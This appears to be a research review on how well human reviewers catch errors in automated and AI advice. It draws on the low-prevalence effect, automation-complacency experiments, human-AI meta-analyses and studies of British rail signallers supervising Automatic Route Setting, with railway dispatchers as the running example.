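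Time pressure can also shift the threshold for objecting, probably in favour of whichever response is quicker. While dispatchers have to phone ADA-PMB's advice through to the signaller, ignoring it saves time, which may be one reason they don't use it when they are busy. Once they can accept it with a click, rejecting it may take longer, because they have to work out another plan. Time pressure could then make them less willing to object.

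### Why people miss rare errors

The better the AI, the less often the person sees it make a mistake, and people are worse at finding things they rarely see. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) describes a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner in which people with no special training searched for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. When only about 2% of the images contained a tool, people missed a significantly larger share of the tools than when half did, and they raised fewer false alarms.

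Experts show the same pattern in their ordinary work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's 14 breast radiologists over nine months. Even then, only about 1% of the mammograms they read showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. False positives rose from 20% in the clinic to 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. The radiologists knew that the second session was a study, so rarity may not explain the whole gap, but they presumably had more reason to be careful in the clinic, where they thought patients were waiting for results.

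Catch rates can fall much further for the rarest targets. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses for rare targets, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

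Wolfe attributes much of the effect to a shift in threshold, where people who expect to find nothing want stronger evidence before they report something. They may also stop looking sooner. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) discusses this explanation and several remedies that failed, such as making people wait before they answer. Mixing in known test targets did help.

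A higher threshold makes sense when errors are rare and all mistakes are equally serious, as the reluctant dispatcher's total shows, but it is dangerous when the rare errors are the ones that can derail a train.

These experiments involved searching images, whereas a dispatcher reads a diagnosis. But there is some evidence that people respond to AI advice in a similar way. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* reports an experiment in which a mock AI drew boxes around letters, and people accepted more of its false alarms as its accuracy increased. People may also keep rejecting good advice. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises earlier research in which people relied more on automation as it became more reliable, but still less than its reliability justified. So improving the AI may lower the catch rate without reducing false overrides enough to compensate.

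As the AI improves, the catch rate would fall even for a reviewer who perfectly balanced checking time against the time lost to missed errors. In one of Lijo's examples, an error takes an average of five minutes to find and ten to repair, but wastes 600 minutes if it gets through. To minimise total time, the reviewer should let errors through in about 0.85% of all work, whether the AI is wrong 5% of the time or 1%. That means catching about 83% of errors when the AI is wrong 5% of the time, but only 15% when it is wrong 1% of the time. A better AI would save checking time but leave the final error rate unchanged, until it became good enough to use without a check. Lijo tested this model only on an AI reviewer. When told that the drafts were ten times more reliable than they were, the AI reviewer checked far less and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of them, compared with none when it was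 given the true rate.

### When the person and the AI make the same mistake

Multiplying the AI's error rate by the dispatcher's gives the rate at which both are wrong only if their errors are independent. In that case, if the AI is wrong 5% of the time and a dispatcher working alone is wrong 10% of the time, both would be wrong 0.5% of the time. But the AI and the dispatcher often share a source of information, so their errors may not be independent.

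JR East's automatic fault log is one example, since a wrong voltage in the log also goes into the diagnosis. A faulty sensor that feeds both the AI and the dispatcher's screen has the same effect. Suppose 20 of the 50 wrong diagnoses in the original example come from bad data that the dispatcher also relies on, and the dispatcher misses all 20 but catches 60% of the other 30. The overall catch rate is 36%, and the total rises to 60.5 errors, more than with no check. A test using only errors in the AI's reasoning would have overestimated the catch rate at 60%.

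Adding a second person helps less than it might seem, for two reasons. First, the result depends on the rule for combining their opinions. Suppose two dispatchers, each with the original catch and false-override rates, judge independently. If either can reject a diagnosis, they miss 8 of the AI's errors and wrongly override about 56 correct diagnoses, making 64 errors in total. If both must agree to reject it, they miss 32 and wrongly override about one, making 33. The second rule produces about half as many errors, but the first does less than half the harm if a missed error counts ten times as much as a false override.

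The other reason is that people tend to miss the same things. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individuals missed 51% of those cells, and a majority vote of seven people missed even more. Voting helps when each person is more likely to be right than wrong, but here the rarity of cancerous cells had biased the students towards missing them.

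How often two checkers miss the same error also depends on the error. Wolfe (2024) found that misses in a search for letters were mostly random, so a second look could catch many of them. But *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* reports that, in one kind of display, people who searched twice missed the same target both times in 12.8% of cases, compared with the 6.8% expected if misses were random.

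### What the formula leaves out

Noticing an error does not always fix it. A dispatcher may correctly reject the AI's diagnosis of a broken transformer and then send the technician to the wrong cable. If r is the share of catches that lead to the right answer, the first part of the formula becomes p(1 − cr). With r = 80%, the dispatcher in the original example corrects 24 errors instead of 30, and total errors rise from 48.5 to 54.5, so the check now adds more errors than it removes. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on US food-assistance payments, also treats noticing and correcting as separate steps. In its combined scheme, cases that the AI flags get no ordinary review afterwards, so if the correction fails, the error remains.

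Some false overrides are harmless, because a dispatcher who rejects a good recovery plan may choose another that is just as good. If only half of the false overrides in the original example caused an error, the total number of errors would fall to about 34.

The formula also compares the check with following the AI blindly, but a railway may want to compare it with having no AI at all, which can lead to a different conclusion. When Schlicker and colleagues made their AI less reliable, participants did better than the AI but worse than people who judged the same recordings without its advice.

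A railway may not know p well enough to use the formula, especially for rare faults. Lijo calculates that a railway would need 352 consecutive audited cases without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.85%. For a type of fault that occurs ten times a year, collecting that many cases would take about 35 years.

Finally, the calculation leaves out what the person does after sign-off. A dispatcher who approved a bad plan may notice ten minutes later that a train is heading towards a track gang, and have the signaller stop it. Some of the 20 missed errors in the example would then cause delay instead of injury. The dispatcher can also have trains stopped for a danger the AI never assessed, such as a tractor stuck on a crossing. A railway could keep someone with the information and authority to do this even if it no longer asked them to approve every diagnosis.

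## Laboratory experiments on people who receive automated advice

It is hard to measure how often staff on a working railway notice errors in automated advice, but in a laboratory researchers can insert errors into the advice and count how many people notice. The experiments below did not involve railway AI advisers, and many used students, but several used tasks similar to a dispatcher's work of diagnosing a fault or approving a plan.

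### Failures that raise no alarm

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people ran a simple flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while software monitored the gauges for malfunctions. The participants had to spot any malfunctions the software missed.

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) give more detail on what appears to be the first of the paper's two experiments, with 24 adults. In each ten-minute block, the pointer on one of four gauges drifted off centre 16 times. If the software caught the malfunction, a red light came on and the software fixed it. If not, the green "OK" light stayed on and the person had ten seconds to press the right key. For some participants the software always caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions,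 for others it always caught 9, and for the rest it switched between these levels every ten minutes. The researchers told everyone to concentrate on steering and fuel, but also warned them that the software was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

After 40 minutes, people whose software kept changing in reliability were catching more than 80% of its failures. People whose software had constant reliability caught a much smaller share, whether it missed two malfunctions per block or seven. The similarity between those two groups is surprising because people usually catch a larger share of failures when failures are more common (the low-prevalence effect). The groups were small, so the experiment could have failed to detect a moderate difference between them. Still, constant reliability seems to have reduced people's attention more than high reliability did.

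The software detected nothing during the last 20 minutes. People who were used to consistent software improved, but still caught fewer malfunctions than the others.

People's other tasks also affected how well they detected failures. When Parasuraman and colleagues asked people only to watch the gauges, the participants detected failures very efficiently regardless of how the software behaved. Railway controllers rarely have only one task. The closest railway equivalent is software that screens inspection images or checks for conflicts between trains, where the screen looks normal if the software misses something.

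### A wrong diagnosis in a simulated control room

With sign-off, the software gives the person a definite answer, and the person must decide whether to believe it. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, studied this with a simulated life-support plant for a space capsule. When an alarm went off, participants had to identify which of nine faults had occurred, such as a leaking valve or a broken sensor, and order the right repair. They also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and respond to a signal that appeared at random.

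In the first experiment, 56 engineering students spent a 4.5-hour session learning the plant and passed a test on its faults. Fourteen then worked without help. The other 42 had one of three versions of an aid that named the fault. The simplest gave only the diagnosis, the next also listed what to do, and the most automated carried out the whole response once the student approved it.

Students could check the diagnosis against the plant's own readings, such as tank levels and flow rates. Each reading stayed hidden until the student clicked on it, so the researchers knew which ones each student had opened. Two to four readings were enough to confirm most diagnoses. The researchers told the students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check its diagnoses before ordering a repair.

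While the aid was right, students who had it ordered the correct repair on the first try in about 100% of cases, compared with 91% for those working alone. All three versions of the aid gave the same diagnosis, but students with the most automated version took about 21 seconds per fault, compared with about 28 for those with the other two. Students apparently accepted the diagnosis faster because the most automated version did the rest of the work for them.

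After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students who had the aid (43%) followed it. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. The results did not differ significantly between the three versions of the aid.

The catch rate was therefore 57%, close to the 60% assumed for the dispatcher in the worked example. But the students almost never rejected a correct diagnosis, so their check did much more good than the dispatcher's. Over the 19 faults, students with the aid made about 0.4 errors on average, compared with one if they had always followed it and about 1.7 if they had worked without it. They probably rejected so few correct diagnoses because the readings always settled whether a diagnosis was right. A dispatcher checking a recovery plan has no such readings.

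The catch rate varies a lot. Manzey and colleagues summarise two earlier studies with the same kind of plant. In one, 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and in the other, 75% did. Loft (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, found a similar problem in a task closer to dispatching, in which people looked for conflicts between aircraft. People using the aid were more accurate than people working manually when the aid was right, and made more errors when it was wrong.

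### Not looking, and looking without seeing

Only seven of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had not checked it. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed to discover the mistake.

Students who caught the error spent longer than usual on the readings, presumably because they had noticed that something did not fit, while those who missed it spent no longer than they had when the aid was right. Manzey and colleagues suspected that the students who missed it were still going through the steps of checking but no longer taking in what they saw. This resembles inattentional blindness, in which people miss something they are looking straight at because their attention is elsewhere.

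To test this, the researchers ran a second experiment with 88 engineering students and the most automated version of the aid. They stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had been. This time only 11 students accepted the wrong diagnosis. Six had not opened all the necessary readings. Of the five who had, four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but the displayed flow was much lower. Only one student knew the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and he could not clearly explain why.

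Four people is a very small group. A memory test also cannot fully distinguish a reading the student never took in from one the student took in but later misremembered to match the diagnosis. But only four of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis had similar trouble recalling what they had checked, so forgetfulness alone is an unlikely explanation.

A railway can tell whether dispatchers are failing to look by logging the screens they open, and its software could block sign-off until they have opened the right one. Neither measure would have stopped the 11 students in the first experiment, whose logs showed a complete check. To find people who look at a screen without taking in what it shows, the railway has to ask them what the reading was or see how they respond to a wrong diagnosis.

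Students were most likely to leave the hardest checks unfinished. They completed about 98% of the necessary steps for simple faults, but 91% for the most complex faults, where they had to intervene in the plant to tell two possible causes apart. Students with the most automated aid left out more of these steps than the others, usually the interventions. The railway equivalent is a measurement that requires someone to walk along the track, like the resistance test in JR East's example. JR East's system lists that test among the next steps, which should make it harder to skip.

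In the second experiment, students were less likely to follow the aid's final, wrong diagnosis if they had already seen it make a mistake. Of the 44 who had seen one earlier wrong diagnosis, 2 followed the final one, compared with 9 of the 44 who had seen none. Training staff with deliberate failures is based on this effect. A longer run of correct diagnoses did not make students more likely to follow the wrong one, but the longest run was only 20, and a dispatcher could see hundreds.

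### When the software also chooses the action

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared different degrees of automation. The degree is higher when software does more of the job, for instance by recommending a repair as well as naming the fault. People with more automation generally performed better and had less work to do while it functioned, but did worse when it failed. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

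The meta-analysis measured the pattern with rank correlations, which run from −1 to +1. The average correlation between the degree of automation and performance was +0.51 in routine operation and −0.34 when the automation failed and people had to take over. These figures are based only on the order of the results in each experiment, so they measure how consistent the pattern was, not how much performance people lost.

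Most of the harm seemed to come when software went from analysing a situation to choosing the action. Among experiments that included this change, the correlation after a breakdown was −0.90, though this figure appears to rest on just two experiments, one of them the first life-support experiment above. JR East made the same change when it replaced a list of similar past faults with a recommended course of action. ADA-PMB has always chosen the action.

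But the −0.34 applies to automation that stops working altogether. A dispatcher whose ADA-PMB window goes blank knows that it has failed, whereas a bad recommendation looks like any other. The meta-analysis counted following wrong advice as a sign of reduced situation awareness, for which the average correlation was −0.29, though results varied between experiments. In the life-support plant experiment, the degree of automation made no significant difference to how many students followed the wrong diagnosis. Limiting a railway's AI to diagnosis may therefore help dispatchers cope when the AI goes down without making them better at catching its mistakes.

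### When the pair beats both of its members

A person using an AI can do better than they would alone and still do worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) made both comparisons in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

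In the meta-analysis, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

When people outperformed the AI, people and the AI together did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same design for several tasks. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 69%.

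Their explanation is that people who are good at a task also tend to know when to trust their own judgement. In signal detection terms, they have higher sensitivity. If the same holds on a railway, an experienced dispatcher working with a mediocre AI might outperform either one alone. A new dispatcher with an excellent AI would probably do better than they could alone, but by overruling the AI they would make the final decisions less accurate than the AI's own. The inexperienced staff JR East hopes to help would be in the same position as the new dispatcher.

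The kind of task also mattered. Pairs lost accuracy when choosing between set options (g = −0.27). They seemed to gain when producing open-ended work such as text or images (g = 0.19), but that gain could be due to chance. Accepting or rejecting a recovery plan is a choice between set options, while drafting one with the software is closer to open-ended work. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

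The results behind these averages varied widely between experiments, many of which used online workers or students. The comparison is slightly biased against the pair, because whichever of the human or the AI did better alone in an experiment may partly have been lucky. The outcome measures also generally don't account for how much harm each mistake would do.

Time pressure does not seem to make a person and an aid perform better together than the aid alone. In two experiments on time pressure reported in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, which shares its main title with the life-support paper, the person and the aid together mostly did worse.

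### Advice from generative AI

Older aids gave short answers, but generative AI can also explain its answers in fluent prose. If good explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice, people would catch more errors and reject correct advice less often.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested richer forms of advice, including explanations in natural language, from an AI that was right 75% of the time. With the plainest version, participants followed 67.8% of the correct advice and overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice. With the richest version, they agreed more often whether the advice was right or wrong, following 77.4% of the correct advice but overriding only 35.4% of the wrong advice. Their sensitivity (d′) was about 0.3 with the plainest version and 0.4 with the richest, far below the 2.13 of the dispatcher in the worked example.

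Across all versions, participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of cases. Only about a third of those overrides were justified, so participants would have done better by always following the AI. Richer advice reduced the total number of errors because participants rejected good advice less often, though they also accepted more of the AI's errors. This result assumes that everyone who overrode wrong advice then chose correctly.

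*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although some of the explanations contained significant errors. It also cites two 2026 meta-analyses in which clinicians with language models did better on average than clinicians without them on several measures of diagnosis. The benefit varied widely, and the underlying studies had a substantial risk of bias.

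Generative AI also differs from the life-support aid because people can ask it questions. *Who's the Leader?* (2025) observed beginners using ChatGPT to find faults in machine-learning code. Some led the conversation by asking specific, planned questions, while others asked open-ended ones and followed whatever ChatGPT suggested. ChatGPT helped everyone to some extent, but small differences in its suggestions could change the outcome drastically. The log entries that JR East's generative system writes in advance seem likely to encourage dispatchers to follow the system's suggestions.

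Overreliance is harder to measure in a conversation than in a single diagnosis. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that language models' long and varied answers complicate the usual measures. For example, an AI might correctly identify a faulty cable but recommend switching to a spare circuit that is also damaged. A dispatcher who accepts the diagnosis and questions the spare circuit has caught an error, but a record of accepted and rejected proposals might not show it.

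*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) comes closer to plan approval, since people had to judge a language model's plans for writing tasks as well as the results. The study counted missed errors separately from unnecessary corrections. When the software prompted people to examine a plan's assumptions, they gave less accurate feedback than any other group, including those who received no prompt, so a prompt to think critically will not necessarily help.

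There is much less evidence from industrial equipment. In *Intelligent Manufacturing Support* (2025), three equipment operators at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States rated a language model's answers to six questions, two of them about troubleshooting. These ratings show whether operators find the answers useful, but not whether they would notice a wrong one. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) studies wrong explanations that a language model wrote for operators. The paper states that it assumes these explanations would mislead an operator and has not tested this.

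The recent experiments provide some evidence that fluent advice makes people agree with it more often, but little evidence that it helps them spot errors. Nearly all of this evidence comes from medicine, programming or writing.

### How far students stand in for controllers

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning questioned whether existing laboratory data could support design decisions for complex workplaces. They then tested the lumberjack effect in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator with different degrees of automation. The crews' situation awareness rose with more automation, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts that it falls. The predicted effects on workload and on performance after a failure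 did not appear.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the study had not tested their claim, because a valve in the plant failed while the software that supported the crews kept working. The researchers measured awareness by asking operators which readings were important, not what the readings were, so the measure may partly have captured general knowledge of the plant. Each arrangement of the experiment had only eight crews, perhaps too few to detect an effect, and the study did not measure routine performance. The operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect.

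The objection about the valve is the most relevant to sign-off. The software did not give the crews wrong advice, so the experiment did not test whether they would have caught wrong advice. But the reply does not offer a better experiment with licensed crews. Wickens and colleagues concede that few of the studies in their meta-analysis involved real operators in complex settings, and they call the question open.

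An experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001), described by Manzey and colleagues, provides better evidence that wrong advice can mislead professionals. Pilots used software that indicated where ice had formed on the aircraft. Compared with having no software, they made more correct decisions when it was right but did worse when it was wrong, mainly because they followed it even though they could feel the aircraft behaving differently.

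Pathology experts have made similar mistakes. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), they estimated whether the percentage of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, and then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they changed a wrong answer to a right one 29 times and a right answer to a wrong one 38 times, or in about 7% of assessments. This 7% is not comparable with the 43% of students who followed the wrong diagnosis, because the 560 assessments include cases where the AI was right and cases where the expert was already wrong. The experts were not misled more often under time pressure, but when they were misled, their estimates were further from the truth.

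So the effect carries over to trained people, but the percentages from student experiments may not. Unlike the students, controllers know their equipment from years of work, can phone a technician or a colleague, and have a stronger reason to check because a mistake could hurt someone. But the students had the advantage of an explicit warning to check, given shortly before the test, and of readings that always showed clearly whether the aid was wrong. A real signalling fault may produce measurements that fit several causes.

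The largest gap between these experiments and real work is the time people spend with the aid. The students used it for a few hours, but Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that habits of relying on automation usually develop over months or years. They think their experiments may underestimate how much people struggle when they have to work manually again. Newer control-room studies do not always use experienced operators either. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) compared AI support with other aids in a simulated chemical plant, but most participants were master's students, and the average age was 25. Some evidence does come from rail, including a simulator study with expert participants that, according to Balfe in *Impact of Automation*, confirmed some of the laboratory results.

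## Studies of rail controllers working with automation

Balfe's simulator study is part of a longer investigation of Automatic Route Setting (ARS), software that has set routes for trains in some British signalling centres since about 1989. Balfe (2010, *Appropriate automation of rail signalling systems*) also watched signallers at work and interviewed them during three years based at Network Rail's headquarters. Network Rail uses ARS and helped pay for the research, but the findings include plenty of criticism.

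ARS follows fixed rules instead of learning from data, and it acts without needing approval. But the signaller still has to judge whether to accept the software's choice, as a dispatcher with an AI adviser does.

### How ARS chooses between trains

Each day ARS downloads the timetable for its area, including codes for every train's route and times. When a train approaches, the software sets the route ahead of it, and the interlocking checks that the route is safe. ARS also keeps a list of the trains in the area and checks them for conflicts. Two trains conflict if they need the same track in the same direction, the same track in opposite directions, or lines that cross.

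When two trains need conflicting routes at the same time, ARS calculates the weighted delay from letting each one go first, based on the trains' priority, how late they already are and where the timetable sends them next. It then sets the route for the train with the lower figure. The result depends heavily on the weights. One signaller complained that a freight train gained priority as it got later, until ARS let it cross in front of several passenger trains, which all had to brake.

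The software repeats this calculation every ten seconds and acts on the result immediately, so the signaller has no plan to inspect in advance and has to predict a bad choice to stop it. A signaller can ask ARS about a particular train and learn, for example, that another train has priority, but the answer may change before ARS sets the route.

ARS also depends on data that other people enter. If planners leave out a single code, ARS does not recognise the train, and the signaller has to route it by hand. Wrong data can cause worse problems than missing data. One signaller described a train that planners had programmed to run through a section closed for engineering work.

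Some disagreements between signallers and ARS arise from different performance criteria rather than from an error on either side. After engineers had programmed ARS, the railway introduced a measure that penalises trains arriving five minutes late or more. Signallers try to meet this target, but the ARS calculation does not include it. A signaller who holds back a train that is already 20 minutes late, to keep a train that is four minutes late from reaching five, may therefore be right under the new measure even if the decision is wrong under the ARS calculation.

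### Six signallers in a simulator

Balfe, Sharples and Wilson recruited six signallers from a large London signal box, all with at least five years' experience there. Each ran the same half hour of the timetable three times on the box's training simulator. In one run they set every route by hand. In another they used auto-routes, which send each arriving train along a preset path until the signaller cancels it. In the third they used ARS. The order of the runs varied between signallers.

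Halfway through each run, the researchers closed a platform at a busy station, so the signaller had to send trains around it. Signallers rated their workload every two minutes on a scale from 1 to 9, and the simulator scored each run against the timetable. An observer recorded "active monitoring" when signallers sat up to watch the screens and "passive monitoring" when they sat back.

| Method | Average workload before the closure | Average workload after the closure | Timetable score | Passive monitoring per 15 minutes |
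|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 4.4 | 5.5 | 75% | 0.4 minutes |
| Auto-routes | 3.3 | 4.4 | 82% | 3.9 minutes |
| ARS | 1.8 | 3.7 | 85% | 6.1 minutes |

Workload was lowest with ARS throughout, but it rose most with ARS when the platform closed. Signallers who had been watching suddenly had to take over part of the work and, the researchers suggest, rebuild their understanding of the traffic. ARS still helped because it kept setting routes in the rest of the area.

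Both kinds of automation produced better timetable scores than working by hand. The difference between ARS and auto-routes was small enough to be due to chance, and two of the six signallers did better with auto-routes. Scores varied least between signallers when they used ARS. A railway might therefore get much of the benefit from simpler automation, which leaves more decisions to the signaller.

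The signallers sat back far more with ARS, but they sat up again after the platform closed. Sitting back could be a sensible way to save effort when little is happening, or it could be complacency. Posture alone does not show which, because it does not show whether a signaller would notice a train going the wrong way. The amount of passive monitoring varied widely between individuals, and six people are too few to explain why.

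The experiment came close to testing whether signallers catch errors. They had to keep ARS from making mistakes because it could not reliably route trains around the closed platform. However, they did this by forcing the right decisions in advance, and the researchers had no measure of how often ARS would otherwise have been wrong. The simulator also gave only one score for the whole half hour, covering both normal running and disruption.

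The researchers avoided disruptions in which signallers would have to apply the safety rules, partly because of ethical concerns about the consequences if a participant misapplied them. The results therefore provide little evidence about degraded mode.

### Trust, and understanding why the system acts

In the observation study, Balfe watched signallers during ordinary work in four control centres, over 24 sessions of 90 minutes each, and recorded every five seconds what they were doing. On average, signallers spent 48% of the time only monitoring, 9% intervening and 22% on things unrelated to signalling, such as talking to colleagues. Signallers at the same workstation differed a great deal, even though Balfe observed them at the same time of day with nearly the same trains.

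The signallers also filled in a questionnaire about ARS. They all agreed that it performed well in normal running, and most thought it performed badly during disruption. Signallers who intervened often and those who rarely did had similar opinions of its competence. Those who intervened less were more likely to say they understood how ARS worked and why it made its decisions. They also found it more predictable and trusted it more.

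This differs from laboratory studies, in which the automation's competence most strongly influenced whether people used it. Balfe suggests that experienced signallers already know which situations ARS handles badly and adjust their trust to match. If so, telling dispatchers an AI adviser's average accuracy may affect their behaviour less than helping them understand why it recommends a plan.

The evidence for this is limited. The main comparison was between eight signallers who intervened little and five who intervened a lot. The questionnaire had 19 statements, so a few differences between the groups could be due to chance. The direction of cause is also unclear. Understanding ARS may lead signallers to intervene less, or signallers who intervene less may see fewer ARS decisions that make no sense to them.

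The questionnaire also did not test whether signallers understood the system. Six disagreed that ARS always makes the same decision in the same circumstances, although it follows fixed rules. They may have thought two situations were identical when ARS was using a difference they could not see, such as a small change in a train's delay.

Intervening less is not necessarily better. Six signallers said they would have confidence in ARS even when they were uncertain about one of its decisions, and signallers who spent more time away from signalling tasks were more likely to say this. In signal detection terms, signallers who feel they understand ARS may be better at telling its good decisions from its bad ones, or they may be less ready to object. Balfe counted interventions but not how many improved on what ARS would have done, so the results fit both explanations.

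Some misplaced trust by signallers was tolerable because the interlocking still checked every route that ARS tried to set. One interviewee described the interlocking as a net underneath the software. Some fault diagnoses have no equivalent check.

### Blocking the software and working around it

Balfe interviewed eight working signallers and two signalling specialists, and analysed recordings of eight interviews from 1999. Most of the signallers liked Automatic Route Setting (ARS), but they had many ways to stop it from doing things they did not want.

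The most common was the reminder, a marker placed on a signal on the screen that prevents ARS from setting a route to or from it. Reminders are meant for safety, such as keeping trains away from a blocked line, but signallers also used them to control the order of trains. If ARS might let an empty train out of a depot in front of an express, the signaller could put a reminder on the depot signal until the express had passed. In Balfe's simulator study, signallers spent about 14 seconds of each 15-minute phase on reminders with ARS and two or three seconds with the other methods, although all three runs required them to protect the same platform.

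This workaround for delay can create a safety risk. A reminder that protects people on the track has the same function on the screen as one that holds back a late freight train. One signaller worried that colleagues were getting used to removing reminders, which could make it easier to remove the wrong one under pressure.

Signallers also took individual trains out of ARS or switched it off for part of their area. One preferred not to use it at all and saw little point in it with only four trains on his screen. At one centre, staff left ARS permanently off in some places because it could not set the routes for many of the short movements needed there.

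Signallers used ARS's stored contingency plans, its feature most like a recovery plan, the least. The plans can route all trains around a blocked section, but Balfe found no signaller who seemed to have used one, and most did not know which plans were available. The plans were too rigid to match real disruptions, and a signaller dealing with a blocked line had no time to look them up in a manual. Busy dispatchers also leave some of ADA-PMB's advice unused, although that system calculates a new plan for each situation.

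Some interventions were clearly justified. ARS had no information about breakdowns, so it could give priority to a broken-down train and hold other trains behind it. A signaller who noticed could remove the broken-down train from ARS and get the others moving.

In other cases the signaller was mistaken. One signaller saw ARS send a train in an unexpected direction and assumed it had made an error. When he checked the timetable, he found that the train's route had changed and ARS was right. If he had expected the move and blocked it beforehand, he would have made a false override and might never have learned that ARS was right.

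It is generally hard to judge how well signallers supervise ARS, because when they step in before it acts, nobody sees what it would have done. A record of interventions therefore doesn't show whether signallers prevented errors or blocked good decisions. DB InfraGO's figures for Frankfurt have a similar limitation, since they do not separate good rejections from bad ones.

Blame for delays also affected whether signallers stepped in. One thought it was better not to intervene even when ARS was about to make a stupid move, because if he did, the resulting delay would be recorded against him. Most of the others considered themselves responsible for the trains. A railway that uses AI advice could create the same problem by investigating dispatchers who reject a recommendation but not those who accept one.

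One interviewee described the opposite failure. A colleague had walked away from his workstation and was praising ARS with his back to the screens. Meanwhile, ARS set routes that disrupted traffic so badly that he needed about the rest of the shift to sort it out. This is a second-hand story about one person, and other signallers said they would leave ARS alone for only a few minutes.

Signallers received no standard training in ARS. They learned to run each workstation without it, and learned how it behaved from colleagues or by experience. In Edinburgh, where signallers at first preferred to work without ARS, managers insisted that they leave it on. The signallers became better at using it and eventually seemed to prefer it, but its programming and timetable data probably improved over the same period, so practice may not explain the whole change.

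Balfe also describes related work in Sweden and the Netherlands. In Sweden, Kauppi found that automation could surprise controllers by acting against their plans, so they had to turn it off and take over during disruption. Swedish researchers proposed showing controllers how traffic would develop so they could change the plan before a problem arose. In the Netherlands, Lenior and colleagues described signallers who changed the timetable itself, and the automation then routed trains according to the new version. This lets a controller tell the software what to do instead of blocking unwanted moves one at a time. As Balfe describes them, these studies concern control over automation and do not show how often controllers accepted good and bad advice.

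### Testing AI recovery advice

The European research project AI4REALNET is developing AI for railways, power grids and air traffic control. According to *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a progress report on CORDIS, the European Commission's research website, the project covers three arrangements: full human control, people and AI learning from each other, and full control by AI.

The railway work uses Flatland, an open simulator for testing ways to reschedule trains. Mussi and colleagues point out that one difficulty in rescheduling is that it may be unclear how long a line will stay closed, since maintenance can take longer than expected if materials are short.

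In one possible arrangement, the software can check a plan that the dispatcher has made, as well as propose its own. A dispatcher who drafts a plan has to think about where the trains are and what they need, but one who receives a finished plan may approve it without doing so. A fair experiment would compare having the software check plans with having it propose them, using the same disruptions and including some in which its criticism or proposal was wrong.

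AI4REALNET has the tools for such an experiment. Its evaluation framework contains 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios across the three industries. Other software simulates cyberattacks and equipment failures to test how well the AI withstands them and recovers. The project's protocols are designed to measure people's workload, trust and user experience while they work with the AI's recommendations on a shared platform. The progress report, which covers work up to September 2025, gives no results from human dispatchers.

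Researchers could also use the simulated failures to test dispatchers. Suppose the AI receives a false report that a closed platform is open and recommends sending three trains there, while another screen correctly shows the dispatcher that the platform is closed. Researchers could count how many dispatchers reject the plan, then run the same disruption in Flatland with and without the recommendation and compare the delays. This would avoid much of the difficulty of judging a recovery plan on a real railway.

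Schneider (2026) tested another approach, which uses fixed rules instead of machine learning, in five Flatland scenarios. Trains negotiate for track over a short period ahead. When their requests conflict, the rules determine which one is granted and guarantee that no train is refused indefinitely. Dispatchers can inspect the reasons for a local decision and adjust the settings within limits, and the system records changes.

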